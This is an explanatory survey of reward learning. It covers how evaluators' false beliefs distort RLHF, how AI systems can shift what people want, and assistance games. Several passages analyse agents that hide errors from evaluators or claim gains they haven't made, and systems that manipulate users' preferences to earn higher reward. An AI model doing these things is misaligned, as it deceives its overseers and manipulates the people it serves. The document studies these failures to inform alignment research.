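Even knowing the evaluator's beliefs perfectly may not be enough to determine the reward. When CUDA installs successfully, the log is the same whether the agent would have hidden an error or logged it. Suppose the evaluator thinks these two possibilities are equally likely. Her feedback then determines only the average value of the two kinds of success. The true values are 10 and 10, but she would make the same choices if a success with logging were worth 0 and one with hiding were worth 20. If the learner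 settled on 0 and 20, and the chance of success were 50%, it would calculate an average of 8 for hiding errors and −1.5 for logging them.

Lang and colleagues call a return function, which gives the total value of each attempt, feedback-compatible if it correctly predicts all of the evaluator's choice probabilities. They prove that these functions differ from the true one by a constant plus any element of ker B ∩ im Γ. ker B contains every change in value that averages to zero under the evaluator's beliefs, whatever she sees, and im Γ contains the changes that some reward function over states could produce. They call the intersection the ambiguity. Unlike potential shaping, it can change which policy is best. The theorem assumes unlimited data, so collecting more would not reduce the ambiguity.

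In the NumPy example, the ambiguity disappears even though the quiet log still has two explanations. From the evaluator's comparisons of unambiguous logs, the learner can infer how much a visible failure lowers the reward, and therefore how she would value stopping after Python if she were sure it had happened. Suppose she thinks a quiet log has a 90% chance of meaning success and values it at 4.5 more than stopping. Success must then be worth 4.5 / 0.9 = 5 more than stopping. This calculation works because the same states appear in several logs and their rewards add up.

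Lang and colleagues tested the repair in four cases with a simulated evaluator whose beliefs the learner knew. Standard RLHF failed in all four, while the version that modelled the evaluator's beliefs found the best policy in three. In the fourth, the CUDA example with a 50% chance of success, it still hid errors. Lang and colleagues attribute its success in the other CUDA case to luck, since ambiguity remained, so the repair is dependable only in the two NumPy cases. In another example, they show that some feedback-compatible functions lead to worse policies than standard RLHF does.

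In practice the learner would know B only approximately. If there is no ambiguity, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause at most proportional errors in the inferred values, but the constant of proportionality can be large. Suppose the evaluator thinks a quiet log has only a 10% chance of meaning that NumPy is installed, so she values the log at 0.5 more than stopping. A learner that assumes 5% would infer that success is worth 10 instead of 5.

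### Noticing a flaw once

Lang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody forms a probability distribution over every sequence of events that could have produced a log. Lang and Forré therefore describe a person's beliefs as a list of features and how strongly she thinks each is present. The actual value of an attempt is the weighted sum of its real features, and her feedback is the sum of the features she believes it has, using the same weights.

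In one of their examples, an evaluator judges code by whether it is valid, simple, and free of syntax errors and security vulnerabilities. She misses a vulnerability in one piece of code. Suppose valid code is worth 3 to her and a vulnerability is worth −8. She gives this code 3, although it is worth −5. If she notices no vulnerabilities in the other code either, her feedback contains no information about how she values them, so the learner could infer any value, including a positive one.

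Adding one piece of code whose vulnerability she does notice solves the problem. She scores it −5, and the difference between this and her score for similar code without a vulnerability is the missing −8. The learner can then correct her score for the first piece too, provided it knows that she missed the flaw, so she doesn't have to judge every piece correctly.

The general condition is that the real features of every possible attempt must be a weighted combination of features she believed she saw in some observation. Lang and Forré call such a belief model complete. In particular, for every kind of flaw that could occur, she must sometimes believe it is present. A dataset of flaws she always misses doesn't satisfy this condition, however many examples it contains.

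Prior knowledge about the reward can sometimes replace the missing observation. Lang and Forré consider a hand that presses a button on a 2 × 2 grid, while the evaluator looks from below and can't tell the two rows apart. Adding 1 to the reward for pressing in one arrangement and subtracting 1 in its mirror image wouldn't affect her feedback, because the two cancel in her average. Prior knowledge that she doesn't care about the scene's orientation lets the learner rule out this change.

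The learner also doesn't need to know exactly which features the evaluator uses. A substitute model is enough if it is complete and can reproduce any combination of real values and feedback that the true model allows. Lang and Forré propose building one from large AI models, whose internal representations often encode human concepts linearly. The developer would fit reward weights to a representation of what the evaluator understood, then apply the same weights to a representation of what really happened.

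If part of the record was simply missing from the evaluator's view, the same AI model can produce the first representation from only what she saw. The procedure is then close to ordinary RLHF, except that the reward model receives the full record only after fitting.

This is harder if she saw the code but didn't understand it, because the first representation must then leave out what she missed. Lang and Forré suggest prompting the model to think like a typical evaluator, or using an earlier, less capable version of it. They call this the most speculative part of the proposal and offer no experiments. A prompt might change what the model writes while its internal representation still encodes the vulnerability. The fit would then treat her approval as approval of vulnerable code.

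### Mistaken beliefs about what will happen

An evaluator can see an entire plan and still misjudge where it will lead. In *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, Shaheen, West and Zhang (2026) tested how such mistakes affect feedback. They asked 211 people, nearly all from Arizona State University, to help a cartoon elf plan a route to a cookie across a grid with holes. They told some participants that the ground was stable and others that the tiles slipped towards the holes. The goal was the same for everyone, and nobody saw the elf carry out a plan.

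Participants compared pairs of routes, redrew proposed routes, and placed obstacles that stopped the elf and forced it to replan. Those who had read that the ground was stable gave feedback closer to the best routes for stable ground, by roughly one standard deviation. Shaheen and colleagues found no sign that this difference depended on the type of feedback, so replacing comparisons with corrections would not avoid the problem. A learner that knew the ground was stable, but not that the person thought it was slippery, would infer that she dislikes walking near edges.

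Participants also rated how likely the elf was to slip. The analysis attributes about 0.6 standard deviations of the difference to this rating when the pictures showed dry grass, and 0.3 when they showed ice. These estimates are less certain than the overall effect, because the experimenters randomised the text but not the beliefs. The rest of the effect may reflect beliefs that a single rating doesn't capture. Some participants may also have taken the text as advice on what to choose, since one version began with "Relax" and the other with "BE CAREFUL!"

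Beliefs about the future matter even more when a person judges an unfinished attempt. If a robot has stopped one step from the desk, her opinion of its walk depends on whether she expects it to take that step. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) models her judgment as the sum of the reward already collected and the reward she expects to follow. The paper doesn't address events she can't see.

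### When beliefs and wants can't be separated

Shaheen and colleagues don't propose a way to correct for mistaken beliefs, but they point to earlier methods that estimate a person's reward and her model of the environment together. Such joint inference fails when the feedback depends only on a combination of the two. For example, suppose a person treats each crossing of the rug that sometimes stains as a loss of 4. She may think a stain has a 10% chance and count it as a loss of 40, or think it has a 40% chance and count it as a loss of 10. Her choices depend only on the product, so the learner can estimate the 4 more precisely by watching more walks in the same room, but it can't tell which explanation is right.

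If the robot convinces her that the real chance is 5%, the expected loss becomes 2 under the first explanation and 0.5 under the second, so the robot can use her next choices to distinguish them. This works only if the learner knows what she now believes and her dislike of stains hasn't changed. If she doubts the robot and lowers her estimate only slightly, a learner that assumes she fully believed it will overestimate how much she minds stains.

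A learner can also obtain the missing information by asking. *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models* (Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues, 2026) considers users who leave out part of a goal because they think the agent will achieve it anyway. Someone who believes every route to the desk passes the window might not mention that she wants the robot to go to the window. More instructions from the same user would probably leave out the same thing. The method looks for bottleneck states, treats them as possible unstated goals, and asks the fewest questions needed to find a policy guaranteed to achieve what the user wants.

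*More than Irrational* infers both a user's memory limit and their current beliefs from behaviour alone, without asking new questions. This relies on a stronger assumption, since it requires an explicit model of how limited memory distorts beliefs, as well as knowledge of the environment. If the user's beliefs are wrong for another reason, such as a false report from the learner, the method would wrongly attribute them to forgetting.

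### Changing the view

In the CUDA example, the developer could add the agent's commands to the log. Each outcome would then look different from the others, and an evaluator who understood the commands would give every attempt its actual value. RLHF would train the agent to log its errors when the chance of success is 50% and to stop when it is 10%.

A learner that models the human's beliefs doesn't need her to see the commands every time. Some comparisons between the two kinds of success, with the commands visible, would rule out the values of 0 and 20. Standard RLHF benefits less from a mixture of informed and uninformed judgements. If it averaged the informed score of −5 for a hidden failure with the uninformed score of −2, more than two thirds of the judgements would have to be informed before hiding errors stopped being advantageous.

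The agent must also be unable to alter the extra information. If it could delete commands from the log, for example, it would have a new way to hide failures. Lang and colleagues leave out the more direct problem of agents that report their own results, such as a system that manages someone's savings and claims gains it hasn't made.

A complete record may not help an evaluator who can't take it all in. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) gives limited time and capacity as reasons why evaluators judge only part of what an agent does. Watching the results can correct some mistaken beliefs, but Shaheen and colleagues point out that a cautious person may prevent the action that would correct theirs. Someone who thinks the tiles are slippery will keep stopping the elf before it reaches the edge, and so never see it walk past safely.

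## What is the true reward if the learner changes what the human wants?

When a robot praises a rug until the robot's owner comes to care about the rug, her reward function changes. Even if the robot knows exactly what she wanted before the praise and what she wants now, its designer still has to decide which of the two reward functions it should serve. This differs from the case of an evaluator who misreads a log, because her reward function stays the same and better evidence about her beliefs could help the learner infer it more accurately.

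Neither a person's current wants nor their earlier ones should always take priority. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes someone with health problems who asks an AI assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget this and order fast food. Many people would want the assistant to hold her to the earlier request. But if someone at 20 tells an assistant never to let them leave the city, and at 50 wants to live by the sea, it would be strange for the assistant to refuse to let them move.

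### Do AI systems change what people think and want?

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues randomly assigned 1,506 people in the United States to three groups and asked them to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. One group wrote without help. The other two had a GPT-3 writing assistant that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. Hidden instructions made the assistant argue for social media in one group and against it in the other.

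People with an assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue that social media is good if the assistant was favourable, or bad if it was critical. Convenience explains only part of this effect, because people with an assistant still wrote 63% of their sentences entirely themselves, and the effect remained among those who spent four to six minutes on the task.

Their own opinions moved too. In a survey after the task, 45% of people who had used the favourable assistant said social media is good for society, compared with 35% of the control group. On the full answer scale, the favourable assistant shifted opinions by 0.22 standard deviations, and the critical assistant shifted them by 0.19 in the other direction. Few people noticed the slant. Only 10% of those whose assistant shared their view thought its suggestions were unbalanced, as did 30% of those whose assistant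 disagreed with them. A developer therefore couldn't rely on users to report this kind of influence.

The control group had no assistant, so comparisons with it include any effect of having help. But the two assistants moved people's opinions in opposite directions, which help alone can't explain. The survey came soon after the writing, so the shift may not have lasted. Jakesch and colleagues also chose to give the assistants a strong slant. An opinion about social media isn't a reward function, though it would affect how someone rates a chatbot's answer on the subject.

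*AI emotional support is better only when chosen, but shifts preferences* (2026) provides more direct evidence about wants. In two experiments, people who had shared their emotions with an AI became more likely to choose an AI over a human the next time. They chose straight after the conversation, so the effect may be brief. They may also have found the AI a better listener than they expected, which would mean that their beliefs changed rather than their wants.

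Some preferences seem to be stable. In *PRISM-X* (2026), people who had described in 2023 how they wanted AI to behave reread their descriptions in 2025. The share who used language models daily had risen from 5% to 32%, but 92% agreed that the old description still reflected their preferences. Agreeing with one's own old statement is easier than writing the same one again, so this figure may overstate how stable their preferences were.

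### A reward function that can change

In a Markov decision process, the reward function stays fixed while the state of the world changes. Carroll and colleagues define a Dynamic Reward Markov decision process (DR-MDP), in which both can change. It adds a set Θ of cognitive states. A cognitive state θ includes anything that affects how the person evaluates what happens, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions, and each θ has its own reward function R_θ. The transition rule

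T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

gives the probability that action a changes the state of the world from s to s′ and the person's cognitive state from θ to θ′.

The designer can use any θ to evaluate the whole process. A policy is optimal with respect to θ if it maximises the expected total of R_θ over all H steps, including steps at which the person is in a different cognitive state. If one policy is optimal with respect to every θ the person could reach, the designer can choose it. Carroll and colleagues call a DR-MDP normatively ambiguous if no such policy exists.

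In the main example, an AI system can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing at each step. Showing them makes him a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state. In his natural state Bob scores each act of influence at −100, and as a conspiracy theorist he scores it at +100. Natural Bob wants the system never to show him such material, even if he later becomes a conspiracy theorist, while influenced Bob wants it always to do so, even if he later stops being one. No policy satisfies both, so the example is normatively ambiguous.

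Suppose the designer scores each action by Bob's judgement at that moment, and doing nothing scores 0 in his natural state. The first act of influence costs 100, because natural Bob judges it, and each later one earns 100. Constant influence over H steps therefore earns

−100 + 100·(H − 1) = 100·(H − 2).

With two steps, the system breaks even. If there are more steps, the best policy is to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist and keep him one. Over ten steps, this policy scores +800 by Bob's judgement at each moment, −1,000 by natural Bob's judgement and +1,000 by influenced Bob's.

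Treating Bob's cognitive state as part of the state of the world turns the DR-MDP back into an ordinary Markov decision process. This doesn't avoid the problem, because the designer still has to choose a reward for each combination of world and cognitive state. The natural choice is to use R_θ whenever Bob is in state θ, which leads to the policy that converts him.

Most people would say that natural Bob is the better judge, but this can't be derived from the scores. Suppose the system offers piano practice instead of conspiracy theories, and Bob hates it at first and comes to love it, with the same scores as before. Many people would now side with influenced Bob, or at least hesitate. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the formal structure of a DR-MDP may not be enough to identify the right objective. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that perfect knowledge of a person's behaviour doesn't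 determine her reward function. In Bob's case, the designer knows every reward function he could have and how each action would change it, but still needs a normative assumption to choose the objective.

### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives for a DR-MDP. In this table, inaction means the policy of always doing nothing, and the natural course of a person's wants is how those wants would develop under inaction.

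| Objective | Whose judgement it uses | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Rewards influence that makes the person easier to please later |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Rewards influence even more strongly, because earlier objections don't count |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Locks in early preferences, and can still reward influence |
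| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have been at each moment under inaction | Gives up on improving the person's wants beyond their natural course, and can still reward influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, but the policy must leave the natural course of their wants unchanged | Often recommends inaction or something close to it |
| Myopic reward | The person at each moment, with the system looking only one step ahead | Rewards influence that pays off at once, such as clickbait, and makes the system less capable |
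| Privileged reward | One version of the person that the designer considers correct | Requires the designer to choose that version, and can still reward influence away from it |
| ParetoUD | Every version the person could become | Often recommends inaction |

Existing systems already optimise some of these objectives, whether or not anyone chose them. Recommender systems that use reinforcement learning to maximise clicks optimise something close to real-time reward, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. Carroll and colleagues compare standard RLHF to final reward, because raters judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have persuaded them. A final-reward system would convert Bob even if it could act only once, because the influenced Bob would judge that action and give it +100.

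The incentive under real-time reward doesn't depend on the particular numbers in Bob's example. Carroll and colleagues consider a person with two possible reward functions, where one action permanently changes the first into the second. If the best average reward after the change is higher than the best without it, a system that maximises real-time reward over a long enough period will always make the change. It will do so even if the new wants are better only in being easier to satisfy, as a taste for a product that is always in stock would be.

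Judging everything by the person's initial wants removes this incentive, because the system can't change what the person initially wanted. Armstrong and colleagues call such a reward uninfluenceable. But the result depends on when the developer fits the reward. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist by then, the best policy is to keep him one and to convert him back if he ever recovers. Carroll and colleagues also describe a therapy chatbot whose user, Charlie, at first approves of his unhealthy patterns of thought. A chatbot that serves his initial wants would encourage those patterns even if he would otherwise have come to question them. Retraining it from time to time might not help, because by then he might ask for more of the same encouragement.

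A system that optimizes the human's initial reward can also have an incentive to change what the human wants. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even though he doesn't expect it to make him happy. He won't pursue it unless his assistant motivates him, and once he is a poet he will hate it. By his initial judgement, the assistant should make him a poet and keep him one. His real-time reward would then be −10 at every step, and Carroll and colleagues note that similar examples can make it arbitrarily low.

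The natural shifts reward has the same flaw. It applies the counterfactual repair from the theory of riggable learning, with inaction as the default policy, so the system can't influence which preferences are used to evaluate it. But the poet would have kept his ambition under inaction, so making him miserable still scores well by those preferences. An uninfluenceable reward stops a system from changing a person's wants in order to be evaluated by an easier standard, but the system can still change them when doing so helps it meet the fixed standard.

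Carroll and colleagues designed the last objective, ParetoUD, to allow some influence without deciding which version of the person is right. A policy π is unambiguously desirable (the "UD" in the name) if every version of the person considers it at least as good as inaction:

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every θ in Θ,

where EU_θ is the expected total reward as θ judges it and π_noop is inaction. Among these policies, the objective selects one that can't be improved for any version without making it worse for another. It would permit teaching or therapy that every version of the person approves of. In Bob's case it permits nothing, because natural Bob loses 100 each time the system shows him a conspiracy theory.

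The rule also counts the preferences of versions of the person who will never exist. A more persuasive system could bring about more cognitive states, so its policy has to satisfy more possible versions of the person, some of whom may want strange things. If a system could make Bob hate being helped, that possible Bob's preferences could rule out ordinary help. Carroll and colleagues accept that the method is conservative, and suggest that if only inaction qualifies, the developer should reconsider whether to build the system.

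Three of the eight objectives depend on inaction. For a chatbot that a person chooses to open, inaction could mean an empty reply, a different chatbot or a conversation with a friend, and what she wants might develop differently in each case.

### Past wants, future wants and adapted wants

Philosophers asked which wants should count long before anyone asked it about AI. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) considers the view that a rational person should be temporally neutral, giving equal weight to all the times of her life. If what is good for her is getting what she wants, this implies that she should now try to fulfil some desires she has lost and will never have again. A woman who longed at six to be a train driver would have a reason to become one at forty. Parfit finds this implausible, which counts against using the initial reward when the old want has simply gone.

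A defender of temporal neutrality can avoid this conclusion by denying that what is good for people is getting what they want. Parfit considers two alternatives, that happiness is what matters or that some things are good for people whether or not they want them. The learner would then need to find out what makes a person's life go well, and that person's choices would be only one kind of evidence.

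People's judgements can also change when nobody has influenced them. In another of Parfit's cases, a patient wakes up in hospital with no memory of the previous day. He either had a ten-hour operation yesterday or will have a one-hour operation later today, both without anaesthetic, and he doesn't know which. He hopes he has already had the ten-hour operation, as most people would. But a week earlier, when both operations would have been in the future, he would surely have preferred one hour of pain to ten. His judgement of the same two possibilities has reversed merely because time has passed.

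Optimizing for the human's final reward can go wrong even when the learner doesn't manipulate them. If people care much less about pain once it is over, a system evaluated only by their judgement at the end has little incentive to spare them pain at the beginning.

People may not be able to identify their own unreliable wants by regretting them, because influence that changes what a person wants may also change which wants she regrets. Parfit discusses a version of the view that reasons depend on present desires, which may give less weight, or none, to desires that a person wishes she didn't have. This would help someone who wants a cigarette and wishes she didn't. But Parfit also describes a man called Proximus, who cares more about the near future than the distant future and will choose a much worse pain later to avoid a mild one soon. Proximus never regrets having this bias now, even when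 he suffers from its effects. Influenced Bob wouldn't regret his new interests either, so they would pass a test based on regret.

In *Sour grapes*, Jon Elster (1982) asks why satisfying people's wants should be the standard for social choices when the range of options may have shaped those wants. The title comes from the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. He doesn't want the grapes because he thinks they are sour, and he thinks so only because he can't have them. Yet if satisfied wants are all that matters, keeping him away from the grapes does no harm. Elster calls this way of forming wants adaptive preference formation. In his account the process is unconscious, as LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* explains, and it relieves the discomfort of wanting something out of reach. This differs from deliberately training oneself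 to want less, as the Stoics recommended.

The same thing could happen on the shopping site. If product B is usually sold out, a customer who liked it may decide that it was never much good and be content with A. The site has not promoted anything or told her anything false. Her choices now correctly show that she prefers A, and the change counts as a success under both real-time and final reward. On Elster's view, her contentment is a poor justification for not stocking B, because not stocking B caused it.

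This view requires knowing what caused her wants, and her current choices don't show that. Another customer might have stopped wanting B because she tried it and disliked it, and the two would now behave identically. A record of what each customer saw and bought over the years might distinguish them, but the designer would still have to decide which causes are reasons to discount a want.

Richard Pettigrew's 2019 book *Choosing for Changing Selves* proposes a compromise that treats a person's past, present and future selves rather like members of a group and evaluates a choice by a weighted average of their values. Suppose doing nothing is worth 0 to both versions of Bob, and influenced Bob gets a weight of w. Each act of influence is then worth 100w − 100(1 − w), so the system should convert him if w is more than one half.

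The answer therefore depends on the weights, and even weights that seem fair can bring back the original problem. If each self is weighted by how long it lasts, and the system converts Bob at the first of ten steps, influenced Bob exists for the other nine and gets 90% of the weight. The policy then scores +800, as it did under real-time reward. To avoid this, the designer has to set weights that the system can't affect, for example by fixing them in advance.

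### When a change of mind is learning

Some influence on what people want is legitimate. People often change their minds because they have learned something, and a system that ignored this would serve them badly. If a robot truthfully tells its owner that the rug is an antique, and she starts to walk around it, the robot should follow her new preference, because she would have had the same preference before if she had known.

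A reasonable test for cases like this is to ask what the earlier person would have wanted with the same information. The test also suggests why natural Bob seems the better judge, since conspiracy theorists usually hold false beliefs. The formal model doesn't show this reason, because a cognitive state combines beliefs and preferences. But the test doesn't settle the piano case, where practice gives Bob a taste that no amount of information would have given him.

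In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue that designers should judge how a person's preferences develop, instead of choosing one moment's preferences to satisfy. They want changes in preference to be coherent, well informed, free from manipulation and endorsed by the person on reflection, and to leave her more capable of acting for herself. They also divide preferences into layers, from momentary wants to practical goals, identity and lasting values. These layers help with the request for fast food, where a momentary want conflicts with a longer-term goal.

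But someone has to decide when the deeper layer should take priority, and the influenced Bob might reflect on his new views and endorse them too. The findings in Kanwal and Tran's survey of the psychology also make it harder to define an uninfluenced preference. People judge a medical treatment more favourably when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die, even though the figures are equivalent. A learner has to word its questions somehow, so part of the preference it records may come from the wording.

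Another approach is to compare AI influence with a process that people already consider legitimate. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) uses deliberative polls, in which a random sample of citizens reads balanced material, discusses policies in small groups and questions experts. The organisers measure opinions before and after. Hewitt and colleagues asked 4,088 people in the United States to talk to one of six language models. Three quarters discussed policies from four earlier polls, and the rest, a control group, talked about travel.

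The conversations about policy tended to move average opinion on the 65 proposals in the same direction as the polls had. The conversations about travel did not, so the content mattered. This is evidence that some of the influence was learning, or at least resembled it.

The resemblance was incomplete. The polls had brought people's opinions closer together. After conversations with the models, opinions spread out slightly, though the difference from the control group was not statistically significant. The gap between Democrats and Republicans had narrowed by 0.31 points on a scale from 0 to 10 in the polls, but it did not narrow after the conversations. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have told people what they wanted to hear, but the experiment doesn't test this. They also point out that a model could lead people to the same opinions as a poll in a different way, and they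 don't propose the comparison as a training target. A system rewarded for moving people towards the polls' conclusions could score well by manipulating them.

### When the model and the user change each other

In the DR-MDP, the designer chooses an objective and the system optimises it. But a system can also change what people want through repeated ordinary retraining, without planning to. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) studies a generative model, such as an image generator, that developers repeatedly retrain on the outputs its users liked best. Seeing those outputs also changes what the users like.

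Let p_t(x) be the probability that the model produces output x in round t. Users choose among several candidates, with a probability that grows exponentially with each candidate's reward, as in the Boltzmann model. Developers then train the next version on a mixture, in which a share c comes from the users' choices and the rest from a fixed set of outside reference data, p_ref:

p_{t+1}(x) = (1 − c)·p_ref(x) + c·p_t(x)·H_t(x).

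H_t(x) is the factor by which the users' choices raise or lower the share of x. It is higher for outputs with a higher reward.

A list of numbers w_t represents the users' preferences, with one weight for each feature of an output. The reward of x is the sum of its features multiplied by these weights. After each round, the preferences move a fraction α of the way towards the average features of what the new model produces:

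w_{t+1} = (1 − α)·w_t + α·(average features of outputs from p_{t+1}).

If developers use no outside data (c = 1), each possible output has its own equilibrium, in which the model produces only that output and the users' preferences match its features exactly. Wei and colleagues prove that the system converges to such an equilibrium if the output's features are distinct and the system starts close enough to it.

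The result may have little to do with the original preferences. Suppose a user gives the only two kinds of picture, A and B, weights of 0.6 and 0.4. She chooses from a very large number of candidates, the exponential has a constant of 1, and α is 0.1. If the model starts by producing equal numbers of each, then after ten rounds 93% of its pictures are A and her weights are 0.72 and 0.28, and eventually it produces only A and that is all she wants.

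Now suppose the same user starts with a model that produces 90% B. At first she still favours A in her choices, but she mostly sees B, and by the third round she prefers B. After ten rounds the model produces 97% B and her weight on B is 0.74. Eventually the model produces only B and she wants only B. In both cases the model ends up producing exactly what the user wants, but her final preferences are opposite even though her initial preferences were the same.

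Adding enough outside data gives the system a single equilibrium, which it approaches from any starting point. Wei and colleagues prove this when c is below a threshold that depends on how sharply users distinguish between outputs. With the constant of 1 used above, this condition holds only if more than 99.7% of the training data come from outside. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so less outside data may be enough in practice.

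Wei and colleagues tested the theory on image generators with ten classes of images, using simulated users whose preferences followed the formula. Without outside data, when users initially liked only aeroplanes, more than 95% of the model's images were aeroplanes after 20 rounds. Users who initially liked only cats shifted the model's output towards cats. When 90% of the training data were real images spread evenly over the classes, the model kept producing roughly equal numbers of each class, regardless of the users' initial preferences.

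In these runs, the model changed more than the users did. The users started with a strong preference for one class, and α was only 0.01, so after 20 rounds they kept at least 82% of their original weight on that class. In the runs with outside data, the two groups of users therefore still had very different preferences when the models already looked alike. The evidence that users' wants converge comes from the mathematics, which depends mostly on the assumption that real people drift towards whatever they see. But people also get bored, and some react against what everyone else likes.

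If the assumption does hold, outside data prevent lock-in but don't preserve what the user originally wanted. At any equilibrium, her preferences must equal the average features of the model's outputs, or they would still be changing. When the equilibrium is unique, it depends on the outside data and the training process but not on her starting preferences. With outside data split evenly between A and B, the user who began at 0.6 and 0.4 would end up indifferent, as would a user who had cared only about A. Wei and colleagues use this property to choose outside data that keep rare classes above a minimum share of the output, and in their model that choice also determines what users will come to want.

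Agreement between a model and its users at equilibrium is therefore weak evidence that the model learned what they wanted. They would agree whether the model had moved towards the users, the users had moved towards the model, or both had moved towards the outside data. The shopping site's retrained model also came to fit its customers perfectly, but their tastes were fixed, so a developer could recover them from early records. In the example with two kinds of picture, early records would show that the user once preferred A. If the developer went back to serving A, the user would complain that the model had stopped giving her what she wants.

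## Do assistance games avoid the problem?

If a designer scores a learner by the learner's own estimate of a reward, the learner can gain by steering that estimate. In an assistance game, the designer instead scores the learner by the human's actual reward function, which only the human knows. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) proposed this kind of game in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* to formalize the problem of giving a machine the right goal.

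"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" criticizes ordinary inverse reinforcement learning for treating the human only as someone to watch. A person teaching a robot to make coffee would do better to explain the steps, show it where the spare coffee is and let it try than to make coffee as efficiently as she can while it looks on. The standard theory doesn't account for this kind of teaching because it isn't efficient coffee-making.

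### How the game works

The game has two players, a human and an assistant, and goes as follows:

1. Chance picks a starting state s and a reward parameter θ, from a distribution that both players know.
2. The human sees θ and the assistant does not.
3. Both players see the current state and choose their actions, a_H and a_R, at the same time. They then see each other's actions.
4. Both earn the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ).
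5. The state changes in a way that depends on both actions, and the next round begins with the same θ.

A solution is a pair of policies, one for each player, that maximises the expected total reward. Cooperative games in which each player has private information are usually extremely hard to solve. Here θ is the only private information, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that this makes the problem much easier, though still hard. There is always an optimal pair in which the assistant's behaviour depends only on the current state and its beliefs about θ.

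### Why the human teaches

In one of their examples, a person and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. She goes first and makes two items in any combination. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. At the start, it considers all values of θ equally likely.

Suppose θ is 0.48, so she slightly prefers staples. If she does what is best on her own turn, she makes two staples, and the robot concludes that θ is below one half.

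| She makes | Value of her items | The robot makes | Value of its items | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.04 | 90 staples | 46.8 | 47.84 |
| One of each | 1 | 50 of each | 50 | 51 |

She gives up 0.04 on her own turn and gains 3.2 on the robot's. This works even if the robot assumes she is only maximising her payoff on her own turn. Under that assumption, she would choose one of each only if θ were exactly one half, in which case the robot's best response is 50 of each.

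Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect people to depart from expert behaviour when they know a robot is learning from them. In this example the person has a reason to depart from it only when θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55, so the average gain over all values of θ is small, from 69 to about 69.3. The benefit was easier to see in a navigation task with two good areas. An expert demonstration taught the robot little beyond where the best spot was, while an instructive one visited both areas and gave the robot a better estimate of the reward.

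### Why the assistant doesn't distort the evidence

The assistant has a reason to learn about θ because better beliefs lead to better actions. Suppose the shopping site observes one choice by a customer before deciding which product to stock for her. Its prior gives t = +1 and t = −1 equal probability, and its model includes the 2 that promoting A adds to her log-odds. It scores 10 for stocking the product she really prefers and 0 for stocking the other.

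If the site doesn't promote anything and stocks whatever she picks, it is right 73% of the time and its expected score is 7.3. If it promotes A first, stocking whatever she picks is still its best plan, but it is right only 61% of the time and its expected score is 6.1. Promotion raised the score when the score came from the taste the site inferred, but here it lowers the score because it changes what she picks without changing what she prefers.

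The same reasoning applies to any correctly specified assistance game, because its reward is uninfluenceable. An action that only worsens the assistant's evidence leaves it to serve the same θ with less information.

But the assistant doesn't always have a reason to ask. Suppose stocking A for someone who likes A scores 10, while stocking B for someone who likes B scores 1. The site should then stock A even if she picks B without any promotion, because a 27% chance of 10 is worth more than a 73% chance of 1. Her choice can't change the site's decision, so the site has no reason to accept a lower score to observe it.

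### Learning while acting

*Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (Shah, Freire et al., 2020) compares assistance with the more common approach of learning a reward and then optimising it. In one example, a robot has to bake a pie for someone who is busy, without knowing which filling she likes. If it expects that it can ask her later, it can make the dough now and leave the filling until then. A system that has already finished learning can't plan to use a later answer, so it would choose a filling using its current estimate of her preferences. An assistant can also ask only the questions whose answers would affect what it does.

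Shah and colleagues also show that once the designer specifies a policy for the human, the game becomes a planning problem for the assistant alone, with the human as part of its environment. This makes assistance games easier to solve, but the assistant then needs a model of how a person with each possible θ would respond to anything it might do.

### A human whom the assistant can manipulate

In *Biased reward-learning in CIRL*, Armstrong argues that assistance games falsely assume that people know their own values and that they are either rational or depart from rationality in one specific way. He imagines a robot that can manipulate the human on its first move, for example with a trick, a drug or effective propaganda. From then on, she will act as though she had one reward function if the robot manipulates her and another if it doesn't. The robot can predict both kinds of behaviour, but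 it still has to interpret them.

The robot could conclude that her original reward function is the real one and that the manipulation makes her irrational. But her behaviour alone doesn't support this conclusion over the opposite one, for the reasons Armstrong and Mindermann gave. To choose between them, the robot would need a normative assumption, and Armstrong points out that if it could already recognise all its manipulative actions, there would be no problem to solve.

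The robot could instead treat the customer as rational whether or not it manipulates her. Her reward function would then be a compound, with one part that applies if she was manipulated and another if she wasn't. The compound is fixed from the start, so technically the robot can't influence it. But suppose that satisfying a taste for A is worth 10 and a taste for B is worth 1, and that the customer will pursue A if the robot manipulates her and B if it doesn't. A robot that maximises the compound reward will manipulate her immediately. In Armstrong's view, such a robot is choosing her reward in practice, even though in theory it is only learning about it.

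Her behaviour doesn't determine the values of 10 and 1 either. If the part of the compound that applies after manipulation were a tenth as large, she would act the same way, but the site would no longer gain by manipulating her. Its decision therefore depends on its prior beliefs about the scale of each part. Armstrong considers setting the scales so that the two parts are equally attractive. To do this, the robot would have to recognise which rewards are compounds, which is hard because any ordinary reward function can be rewritten as a compound of others.

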